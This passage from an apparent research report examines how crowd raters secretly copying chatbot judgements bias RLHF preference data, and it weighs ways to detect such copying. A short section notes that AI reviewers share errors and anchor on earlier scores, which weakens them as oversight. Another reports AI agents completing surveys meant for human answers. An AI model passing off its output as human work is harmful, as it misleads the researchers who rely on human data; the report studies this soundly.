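The team's own method averaged 68.2% accuracy with 40% of the labels swapped, compared with 62.8% for ordinary training. It trains two reward models, each of which selects the pairs that best fit its current predictions and passes them to the other to train on. This removes many random errors because they are hard to predict. Copied labels may be easy to predict, since the chatbot makes similar choices each time. The method could therefore keep the copies and discard honest labels that differ from them.

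Other work lets the chance of error vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models it as depending on the prompt and the relation between the two answers, which is closer to what copying would do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that complex or ambiguous prompts typically cause more disagreement and that learning from such data remains an open problem. The error rate is uncertain even for HH-RLHF, a well-studied dataset. The same paper estimates that 39% of its labels are noisy, while Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of 20–30%.

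A more flexible formula cannot recover information that the labels do not contain. If 48% of the labels favor the concise answer, people might really choose it 48% of the time. Or they might choose it 60% of the time but have copied 40% of their labels from a chatbot that chooses it 30% of the time, or copied 20% from a chatbot that never chooses it. To distinguish these cases, the requester needs other evidence, such as verified human labels or information about which raters used a chatbot.

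### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on data known to contain labels that raters secretly copied from AI. Researchers would need to know which labels were copied. Existing studies instead use artificial errors, labels openly produced by models, or people who were allowed to use AI.

A requester could test the mixture formula by starting with human labels collected under supervision and replacing increasing shares with a chatbot's choices. Training a reward model and a policy at each share would show at which share their preferences changed. Repeating the test with coin flips in place of the chatbot's choices would separate the effect of copying the chatbot from the effect of losing human labels. To study raters' real behaviour, the requester could have supervised raters relabel pairs from an ordinary project, then compare a reward model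 trained on the new labels with one trained on the originals. The difference would include the effects of carelessness and different raters as well as secret AI use.

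## What happens when several stages are automated

A mediation chain is the sequence of stages between a person's preference and the trained model. A language model can now do the work at every stage, sometimes because the requester arranged it and sometimes without the requester's knowledge.

| Stage | Model use that requesters arrange or often permit | Model use that workers would usually hide |
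|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | The requester generates prompts with a model | A contractor paid to invent prompts takes them from a chatbot |
| Writing answers | Models write the answers that raters compare | A contractor paid to write an ideal answer pastes in a chatbot's |
| Choosing an answer | An AI judge chooses, as in RLAIF | A rater copies a chatbot's choice |
| Giving a reason | A model writes a critique for the rater to read | A rater submits a chatbot's reason as their own |
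| Writing the grading guide | The requester's staff draft it with a model | A contractor paid for their expertise has a chatbot write the criteria |
| Reviewing | Software runs automatic checks | A reviewer asks a chatbot whether the label is right |
| Scoring answers in training | The reward model does this by design | None, though the reward model learns from any copied labels |
| Final evaluation | An AI judge compares the finished models | People paid to compare the models copy a chatbot's verdicts |

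Workers have admitted to secretly using AI for writing and other training tasks. The public evidence that reviewers do so is weaker. It is mainly the ban on AI use in OpenAI's projects, which does not show how often reviewers break it.

A model that writes prompts or answers changes which comparisons people see, and a model that chooses between answers changes which preferences the dataset records. For instance, if chatbot-written prompts never include a grieving user, the data will not show how people want a model to reply to one, even if raters label every comparison honestly.

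At the other end of the chain, the test used to evaluate a reward model may share a source with the labels used to train it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did not use RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, because models supplied the correct answers for several of its categories. Its answer key for factual questions uses verdicts on which GPT-4o and Claude agree. A reward model trained on labels that raters copied from GPT-4o could score well on these questions partly because the labels and the answer key contain the same mistakes.

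### How much of a preference survives

Suppose each stage passes on a preference between two answers with probability p and reverses it otherwise. If the stages make their errors independently, the chance that the record after k stages matches the original preference is:

match = (1 + (2p − 1)^k) / 2

If each stage has a 90% chance of passing the preference on correctly, the result matches the original preference 90% of the time after one stage, 82% after two and 76% after three. The figure for two stages is the chance that both pass the preference on correctly (81%) plus the chance that the first makes a mistake and the second reverses it (1%). After ten stages the result matches 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

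Like labels chosen by coin flip, such errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If 60% of people prefer a concise answer, 55% of the labels will favor it after three such stages.

The formula assumes that each stage is equally likely to reverse either preference. Suppose instead that each stage turns 20% of preferences for the concise answer into preferences for the detailed one and never does the reverse. If people are evenly split, the records again match their preferences 90%, 82% and 76% of the time after one, two and three stages. But after three stages, only 26% of the records favour the concise answer.

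Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, if each stage in a chain works only from the previous stage's output, no stage can contain more information about the original preference than the one before it. A reviewer who sees only a label and a reason can preserve or lose information about the rater's preference, but cannot add any. To add information, the reviewer would need another source, such as a conversation with the rater or a fresh judgement from someone else.

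When a rater copies a chatbot's choice without reading the answers, the label doesn't record the rater's own preference, so later stages can't preserve it. The label may still match what the rater would have chosen, because chatbots often agree with people. But the rater would have submitted the same label even if they would have preferred the other answer.

### When the reviewer uses the same model

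Review helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the rater. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. An independent reviewer who catches 70% of the errors leaves 6% of labels wrong. But suppose the rater copied the labels from a model and the reviewer consults the same model. If the model repeats its judgement 95% of the time, 19% of labels remain wrong.

Review can also introduce errors. If the reviewer's verdict replaces the label, the model's 5% of changed judgements correct 1% of all labels but make another 4% wrong, which raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 23%. An independent reviewer who also overturned 5% of correct labels would still cut that share from 20% to 10%.

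A different model is a better check than the same model, but often not a very independent one. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. If the rater's model and the reviewer's model were each wrong on 20% of pairs, and their errors had the 0.56 correlation that the study measured, the reviewer's model would miss about 65% of the errors made by the rater's model. About 13% of labels would then remain wrong, roughly halfway between the 6% with an independent reviewer and the 19% with the same model.

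In the same study, small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared far fewer errors with the leading models (an average correlation of 0.07). But they were right on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so a reviewer who relied on one would also reject many correct labels.

Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem. When all nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The expected rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. On the same tasks, the paper estimates that panels of ten people contained about twice as many independent votes as the nine models.

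If a reviewer pastes the rater's score into the chatbot along with the answers, the chatbot may stay close to that score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that model judges are less independent when given information about earlier scores. Leaving out the score could reduce the problem.

### AI help that requesters permit

Some requesters give raters AI help because the answers to be judged have become harder to check. Research on this help also suggests how secretly using a chatbot might affect a rater's judgement.

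*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. OpenAI tested it with contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and included fewer imaginary faults than the model alone. They often deleted comments from the draft but less often added their own.

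The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference probably comes from selection, since the contractors with critiques reviewed only answers the critic had flagged. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved ratings, and they warn that critics may introduce new biases that are consistent across labels.

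How much human review improves accuracy depends heavily on what the reviewers see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking on sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Using the majority verdict of people on Prolific for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When those people could also see the web pages and quotations that the fact-checker had found, it rose to 91.3%.

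On the 280 hard sentences, the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without this evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Other groups, who also saw the verdict and the reasoning behind it, reached about 85% when it was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

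The benefit also faded as people improved. In a later round, unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences. Showing people the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A requester who found that AI help worked for new raters would need to test it again once those raters had gained experience.

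A rater who secretly asks a chatbot which of two answers is better will usually get a verdict with an explanation, the kind of help that led to over-reliance in this study. A requester who provides the tool can instead have it show only the evidence. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it.

Warning people that the model makes mistakes may not be enough. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. This gave no overall advantage, but improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's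 answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

How readily people defer to AI also depends on effort and attitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised labelling experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people who liked AI less were more accurate, because they left fewer wrong suggestions in place. Tight time limits could therefore encourage raters to accept a chatbot's verdict even when they are allowed to disagree.

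When labels are subjective, people may adopt most of the model's choices. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment in which 410 raters labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations about health, with five people labelling each quotation. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. This rose to between 81% and 87% when raters saw the suggestions, which they were free to reject. The majority still adopted most of them in a condition where the page disclosed that they came from AI.

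The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Raters who worked alone found four quotations in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A researcher could easily mistake the higher count for a finding about the speakers.

A requester can check whether AI help makes people more accurate on factual questions, but Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer.

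### Training on model output over several generations

The stages so far belong to a single round of training. Over several rounds, one model's output can become training data for the next. This can lead to model collapse, in which successive models lose quality and variety.

Ilia Shumailov of the University of Oxford and his colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. According to Scientific American, researchers start with a model trained on human text, use its output to train a second model, use that model's output to train a third, and so on. Shumailov's team observed collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model. The tenth model, given a prompt about historical English architecture, produced gibberish about jackrabbits. According to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, small errors add up and move the models' responses further and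 further from the original data.

Rare material is especially likely to be lost. Suppose a dialect word appears in 1% of a model's answers and the next model trains on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the word, which would leave the next model no example to learn from. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the 2024 findings as an early stage when errors accumulate and a late stage when rare events disappear permanently.

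Critics replied that the outcome depends on what happens to the human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error levelled off at a fairly low value when each generation's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it. If every generation adds as much generated text as there was human text at the start, the human share falls to a half after one generation, a third after two and a tenth after nine. But the amount of human text stays the same, so each new model can still learn from all of it.

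*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes that mixing human and generated data is enough, arguing that performance suffers unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. One of its comparisons held the dataset at 500 examples, so each generated example replaced a real one. The two results are compatible because adding generated data to human data can keep errors from growing without limit, while the mixture still does worse than a purely human dataset of the same size.

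The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) treats whether data accumulate and what share of them is real as separate questions. It adds that a known condition requiring a minimum share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data, but lists accumulating real data as one way to reduce it.

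### Loops in which people select the output

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. If people select the outputs they like before the next round of training, their choices can steer successive models towards human preferences. Suppose a model gives concise and detailed answers equally often, and people see two random answers at a time. When the two differ, people choose the concise one 60% of the time, and the next model reproduces the mix of chosen answers exactly. The share of concise answers rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten.

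If copied labels have lowered the observed preference to 48%, as in the earlier mixture example, the same process instead reduces concise answers to 49% after one round and 40% after ten, although most people still prefer them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies loops in which someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) summarises research showing that noisy or manipulated selection can systematically pull a model away from what users want. Raters who copy a chatbot can have this effect without intending any harm, provided its choices consistently differ from people's.

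*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that selecting synthetic data by several different preferences can preserve a range of outputs. In its experiments, diversity declined quickly when one objective dominated. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels shift from reflecting several preferences towards reflecting one.

Even honest selection can have unwanted effects when models train on one another's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that each train on real data, generated data and human-selected data. With enough real data in each round, both models settle into a stable state. But increasing human selection for one model also changes the data that reach the other, and the second model's output then returns to the first. This can weaken the benefit of selection or even leave the first model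 less aligned with its users. The proofs rely on assumptions that large language models are unlikely to satisfy, though the team also observed the effect in experiments.

Selection loops may also change the people making the selections. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models a cycle in which a model's outputs shape users' preferences, which then guide the next selection. In such a cycle, even an honest label may partly reflect an earlier model's style.

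### Why collapse and biased labels are different claims

The Mechanical Turk study of medical summaries estimated how many summaries workers had written with AI. It did not train a model on those summaries, so it did not test for model collapse. Accounts for general readers still sometimes treat the undisclosed substitution of AI output for human work as a case of collapse. New Scientist's report on AI trainers included a warning about collapse, and the website Live in the Future calls the Mechanical Turk study "the canary" for it.

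Model collapse can occur when models learn to imitate generated text, and it usually develops over several generations. Preference labels contain no text to imitate, but biased labels can misdirect a policy in a single round, even if the policy still writes fluent and varied prose.

Generated text in a preference dataset does not imply collapse either. In HelpSteer3-Preference, models wrote all the answers, and the raters contributed only the choices between them. If raters copied those choices from a chatbot, the dataset would lose its human contribution even though the answers would be the same.

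The two problems overlap when a data worker writes example answers for a model to imitate. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer adds generated text to the training data, much as in the collapse experiments. Keeping older human text in the dataset may limit this damage, but it would not correct a biased preference label, because that text does not show which of two new answers people would choose.

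## Detecting and discouraging model use in written work

A requester can check the text of summaries, prompts, example answers and written reasons. A script can record how the text got into the answer box, and a reviewer or a program can look for signs of AI in the wording. These checks can suggest that a model wrote the text but cannot show who made the judgement behind it.

### Logs, timing and screenshots

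A task page can log every key press, copy and paste, including the pasted text. A single paste is weak evidence of model use, since 30.7% of the participants in Xu and Malkin's surveys copied or pasted at least once. Their rule for flagging model use ignored passages under 10 words, which are more likely to be small edits, and excluded people who copied only their own writing, perhaps to check its grammar. Logs sometimes contain direct evidence, such as one participant's pasted answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from ChatGPT's page. The participant deleted the label before submitting.

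As in the 2025 keystroke study, such a log misses retyped text and can make someone who drafts in a word processor look suspicious. Gaps in the log can also be informative. When Xu and Malkin tested Anthropic's Claude agent, text appeared in the boxes without key presses, although the page was recording other activity.

Working time is a weaker signal. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* treats a summary as suspicious if the worker finished faster than someone reading 400 words a minute and typing 80. For a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary, the limit is 135 seconds. Few honest workers would be that fast, but many AI users take longer. In that experiment, workers who admitted using AI spent 21.9% less time than the others. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 for everyone else. That difference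 could be due to chance or to the platform, since 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk.

Xu and Malkin also counted how often people switched away from the survey page. Flagging frequent switchers gave the same result as their main rule for 79.9% of participants, only slightly more than the 76.9% they would have matched by flagging nobody.

The supplier in Bob's account used screenshots, which are much better at finding habitual chatbot use than occasional use. Suppose the software takes one screenshot at a random time in every ten-minute period. If a worker has a chatbot open for 30 seconds of one period, the chance of catching it is 5%. If the worker does this in 100 periods, the chance of catching it at least once is over 99%. But a screenshot of an open chatbot window does not show whether the worker asked it for an answer or for the meaning of a word.

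### Classifiers trained on one task

A classifier can learn to recognise AI writing in a specific task. For the prevention experiment, the researchers built one using 724 summaries that workers wrote for the 2019 study and 1,440 that OpenAI's models generated. On summaries held out from training, over 99% of those it labelled as AI-written really were, and it identified more than 96.5% of the AI-written ones.

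To train such a classifier, a requester needs human-written examples of the same task, preferably from before chatbots were common. A supplier starting a new project has no archive of written reasons and would have to pay people to write some under supervision. It would also need to update the AI examples as workers moved to newer models.

### General AI-text detectors

General detectors need no examples from the task, and the best commercial ones now rarely wrongly flag long passages by experienced writers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19. Even with no flags in 495 passages, a detector's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because the passages came from only 99 authors.

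Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested those three detectors and an older open one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. The commercial detectors made few mistakes, but RoBERTa flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the type of text. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off to suit their collection, so the results may be better than a requester would get with a fixed setting.

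Concern about how detectors treat people writing in a second language dates from a 2023 study of essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Stanford HAI, an institute for human-centred AI, reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written, and that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the researchers then had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native. The detectors flagged far fewer of the revised essays, even though AI had helped to write them.

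A newer test shows how much the choice of detector matters. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and a simple detector based on word predictability flagged all of them. Editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32% but lowered the rate of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Because the manuscripts were all human work, a low rate does not show that a detector can recognise AI writing. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

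Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, and neither flagged any. After a Gemini model polished them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates after polishing were 80% and 49%. The model was told to make the text sound more human, so correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags.

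A rater who writes a reason in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to improve it could easily trigger such a flag, even though the choice was the rater's own.

| Test | Human texts | Detector | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | Pangram, GPTZero | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Same | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages of six types | Pangram | 0–0.8% |
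| Jabarian and Imas | Same | GPTZero | 0–2.4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Same | Originality.ai | 0–2.2% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | Pangram, GPTZero | 0% |
| Park and colleagues | Second-language manuscripts, 2018–22 | 13 public detectors | 0–100% |

Neither Park and colleagues nor Karr and colleagues tested current commercial detectors on unassisted writing by second-language workers. The 61% figure is probably out of date for the best products, but these studies do not provide an updated one.

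Most of the texts in these tests were also much longer than the reasons raters write, which NVIDIA asked to be 10 to 50 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most detectors have a recommended minimum length because they are unreliable below it. The detection company Turnitin suggests at least 300 words, and reported that its false-positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only on shorter texts. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked fairly well on passages under 50 words, but they considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages that short.

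Software that disguises AI writing had little effect on the AI detector Pangram in Jabarian and Imas's test. But in Karr and colleagues' test, fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts were flagged after being run through a different disguising product. So passing a detector is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Reviewers' judgement of style

Many requesters rely on their own reading to spot AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use in their crowdsourced data, 28 cited an AI-like style and 28 unusually fast work, while only five had used a detector. Researchers who were worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to answer the survey, which did not forbid it.

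Experienced readers can detect careless AI use fairly well. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study independently rated how likely each participant was to have used AI, and their ratings agreed reasonably well. The rule based on pasting and admissions also flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. The rule alone flagged 11 people, and the researchers alone suspected six. Nobody knew who had really used AI, so the comparison cannot show which method was right when they disagreed.

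A well-chosen question can make the differences between human and AI answers easier to see. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. But someone who admires Turing could give the same answer without using AI, so such an answer justifies a closer look but not rejecting the work.

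### An experiment on preventing AI use

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the final published version of a study run on Prolific in July 2023, tested ways to discourage AI use. The team that ran the Mechanical Turk study of medical summaries conducted it with researchers from Prolific and Microsoft.

They first measured use without any restrictions. They asked 161 workers (168 in an earlier version of the paper) to summarise a medical abstract and gave no instructions about AI. The classifier assigned each summary a probability of being AI-written, from which the team made three estimates:

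| Method | Estimated AI use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count summaries with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Average the probabilities after adjusting them | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Correct the count for the classifier's error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

All three depend on the same classifier, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The keystroke logs provide a better check. The classifier, which had no access to the logs, labelled as AI-written 55% of summaries where the worker had copied and pasted text, but only 9% of those where the worker had not.

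Three weeks later, the team randomly assigned 720 other workers to nine versions of the task, about 80 to each. One version had no restrictions, and the others had a request, a hurdle or both. An indirect request asked for the "best human generated responses possible" and told workers to use their own words. A direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said the researchers would be monitoring them. For the hurdle, the team either showed the abstract as an image, which workers could not copy as text, or disabled copying and pasting.

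The table gives the classifier's estimates of AI use, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Request | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) |
| Indirect | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) |
| Direct | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

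A direct request combined with either hurdle lowered AI use from 27.6% to about 16%, a reduction of just over 40%. On average across the table, each hurdle lowered use by seven or eight percentage points and the direct request by about six. The indirect request lowered it by only two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

With no hurdle, the direct request reduced the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request may therefore have discouraged workers from admitting AI use more than from using it, even though the researchers promised that answers would not affect pay or accounts. The researchers also checked for two strict signs of AI use: impossibly fast work and extra blank lines that ChatGPT's page could add to copied text. Of the 31 workers with either sign, only 11 admitted using AI.

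A hurdle such as blocking pasting may reduce AI use but also remove the easiest way to detect what remains. When the direct request was combined with a block on pasting, nobody showed either of the strict signs, but one of those signs depended on pasting.

### Better summaries that resemble one another

To measure one aspect of the summaries' quality, the team marked the key words in each abstract that described the patients, the treatment and the results. Summaries labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of these words, compared with 31.2% for those labelled as human. The AI-labelled summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of the word sequences that two summaries of the same abstract share, compared with 27.1% for the human-labelled ones.

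A requester who rewards completeness may therefore favour AI users without knowing it. That may be acceptable if the project needs accurate summaries, but more complete summaries may be less useful if it needs to know what different people notice or value. Xu and Malkin saw a similar pattern in answers about drones. Suspected AI users typically mentioned four themes, while other participants mentioned one, but their answers were more similar in meaning than those of the other participants.

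Preventing AI use also had a drawback, as summaries kept fewer key words when the team directly asked workers not to use AI. The researchers suggest that honest workers may have avoided reusing phrases from the abstract in case this looked like cheating.

Xu and Malkin found a larger drawback on Mechanical Turk. When they disabled copying and pasting, 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant answers or replied to open questions with little more than "yes" or "no", and at least 27.5% still appeared to have used AI. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it, though they think blocking it might work better on other platforms.

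They also recommend asking people not to use AI, partly because some AI agents obey the request. Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts to complete a version of the survey that asked for unassisted human answers. Perplexity's agent completed it in seven of 30 attempts, but each time chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI.

### What a false accusation costs

Requesters often act on uncertain evidence of AI use. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers and 16% withheld payment. A contractor on a long project can lose the job over one accusation. On Mechanical Turk, rejections can also disqualify workers from later tasks. A worker with 100 approved tasks and three rejections has an approval rate of about 97%, too low for Xu and Malkin's survey.

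The risk of wrongly flagging a person grows with the number of texts they submit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged very few essays but a larger share of applicants, because each applicant had submitted several essays. Errors also rose when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts, which mean that a text looks partly AI-written.

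Jabarian and Imas describe a false-positive rate of 0.5% as a stringent limit, but raters can submit hundreds of written reasons. If errors were independent at that rate, an honest rater who submitted 200 reasons would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring several flags before acting would protect raters from chance errors. It would give less protection to someone whose natural style resembles AI writing, because the detector may wrongly flag that person's work repeatedly.

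A higher cut-off produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI use. Requesters can use different standards for different decisions. They can leave a doubtful text out of the dataset and still pay for it, as Xu and Malkin did when they paid every participant. They can also require much stronger evidence before dismissing anyone.

Appeals are difficult when the evidence cannot be checked. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. A reviewer's impression of style is no easier to disprove, especially on OpenAI's projects, where reviewers must keep their reasons secret.

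Such secrecy also keeps suppliers from hearing innocent explanations. A supplier could keep its general rules private and still show an accused worker the relevant entry in the paste log, and the worker might then produce the document in which they drafted the text. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories and the writer's explanation alongside any detector score.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

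The evidence that would help an honest worker appeal often comes from close surveillance. A full keystroke log can include sentences the worker deleted, and a screenshot can capture a private message or a medical appointment. Many data workers use their own computers at home, so the monitoring may record much more than the task.

Consent matters partly because people who don't know they are being logged have no chance to close private windows or decline the work. The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* reports that researchers in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study had ethical doubts about logging keystrokes without warning. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. They describe compulsory screen recording as a last resort. They also suggest a locked-down browser, like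 those some universities use for exams, which blocks other programs during the task instead of recording them.

Detectors raise a privacy issue if the requester sends text to an outside company. A rater's written reason from Project Lily, for example, could quote a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, and checking it for AI use would then disclose part of that conversation to another business.

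Some researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues prefer small in-house groups of raters whose work they can check regularly. This costs more per label, but a supervisor can ask raters to explain a choice instead of inferring from their typing whether they used AI.

### When the rater only clicks

A rater who only chooses A or B writes no text to judge or score and has nothing to paste. The rating page can record how long the rater took and whether they left the tab, but honest raters also leave the tab to check facts.

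Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions differently from other participants, but could not tell whether those answers came from a model or from careless clicking. Even a reason that a rater typed unaided is weak evidence that the rater made the choice unaided. A rater can get an answer from a chatbot on a phone, click it and then write a plausible reason in their own words.

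## Detecting model use from the choices alone

When a rater only clicks, a requester can still compare the rater's choices with known answers, with other people's choices, or with the same rater's earlier ones. These checks work well against random clicking but badly against a rater who submits the choices of a competent, consistent model.

### Questions with known answers

Requesters often mix in a few comparisons whose answers they already know, called golden questions. Suppose a supplier includes 20 and requires 16 correct answers. A rater who guesses at random passes 0.6% of the time. A careful rater who gets 90% of such questions right passes 96% of the time, and one who copies a model that gets 95% right passes 99.7% of the time.

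A rater who copies a model's choices does well on comparisons with known answers because those comparisons must have a fairly clear choice, and models do best on clear choices. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes selecting the questions by estimating how certain the preference is. It also examines how well a public reward model predicts people's choices on the 10% of pairs where the model is most confident. If the questions are the ones a reward model is most confident about, a rater who copies a similar model should pass nearly all of them.

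The same paper compares two kinds of check in a preference task on Prolific. One kind is an explicit instruction to pick a particular option, and the other is an ordinary comparison with a clear answer. The ordinary comparisons were better at identifying people who did the rest of the work accurately, because raters can easily spot an instruction. A chatbot can follow an instruction too, so neither kind is likely to stop a rater who copies a chatbot's answers.

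A requester could instead use pairs on which people and chatbots disagree, such as pairs where most people reject the more flattering answer but leading models choose it. If careful raters give the expected answer 90% of the time and the chatbot gives it 20% of the time, a test of ten such pairs with a pass mark of six would pass 99.8% of careful raters and 0.6% of those who copy the chatbot. But finding these pairs requires labels known to come from people, and the pairs go out of date as models change. An honest rater who likes flattery would also fail the test.

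### Agreement with an expert, and repeated questions

Where there is no known answer, a supplier can have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu and colleagues modelled a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. For three of the four public datasets they studied, they calculated that an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater to separate careful from careless work reasonably well. The number is this high because people were almost evenly divided on most pairs. They consider this impractical for a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, since a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

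An expert check also favours copiers. Suppose 80% of people prefer the same answer on every pair. A careful rater and an expert, each with an independent preference, agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A copier whose model always picks the popular answer agrees with the expert 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues convert agreement into the share of pairs that a rater judged carefully:

agreement rate = (1 + c × careful share) / 2

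Here c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences lean the same way, and equals 0.36 in this example. Agreement of 68% gives a careful share of 100%, and agreement of 80% gives 167%, which is impossible. A requester who caps the result at 100% would rate the copier as perfect. A value above 100% could be a reason for suspicion, but an honest rater with very typical tastes could also produce one.

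Liu and colleagues recommend showing raters some pairs twice instead. This saves the expert's time, and raters with unusual tastes only have to give the same answer both times. In their comparison, repeated pairs usually separated careful from careless raters with fewer checks than an expert's answers did, especially on datasets where people were evenly divided.

However, models can also choose very consistently when a comparison is repeated, and careful people sometimes change their choice, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Swapping the order of the two answers in the repeat would expose a model with a strong order bias, but Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in some leading models.

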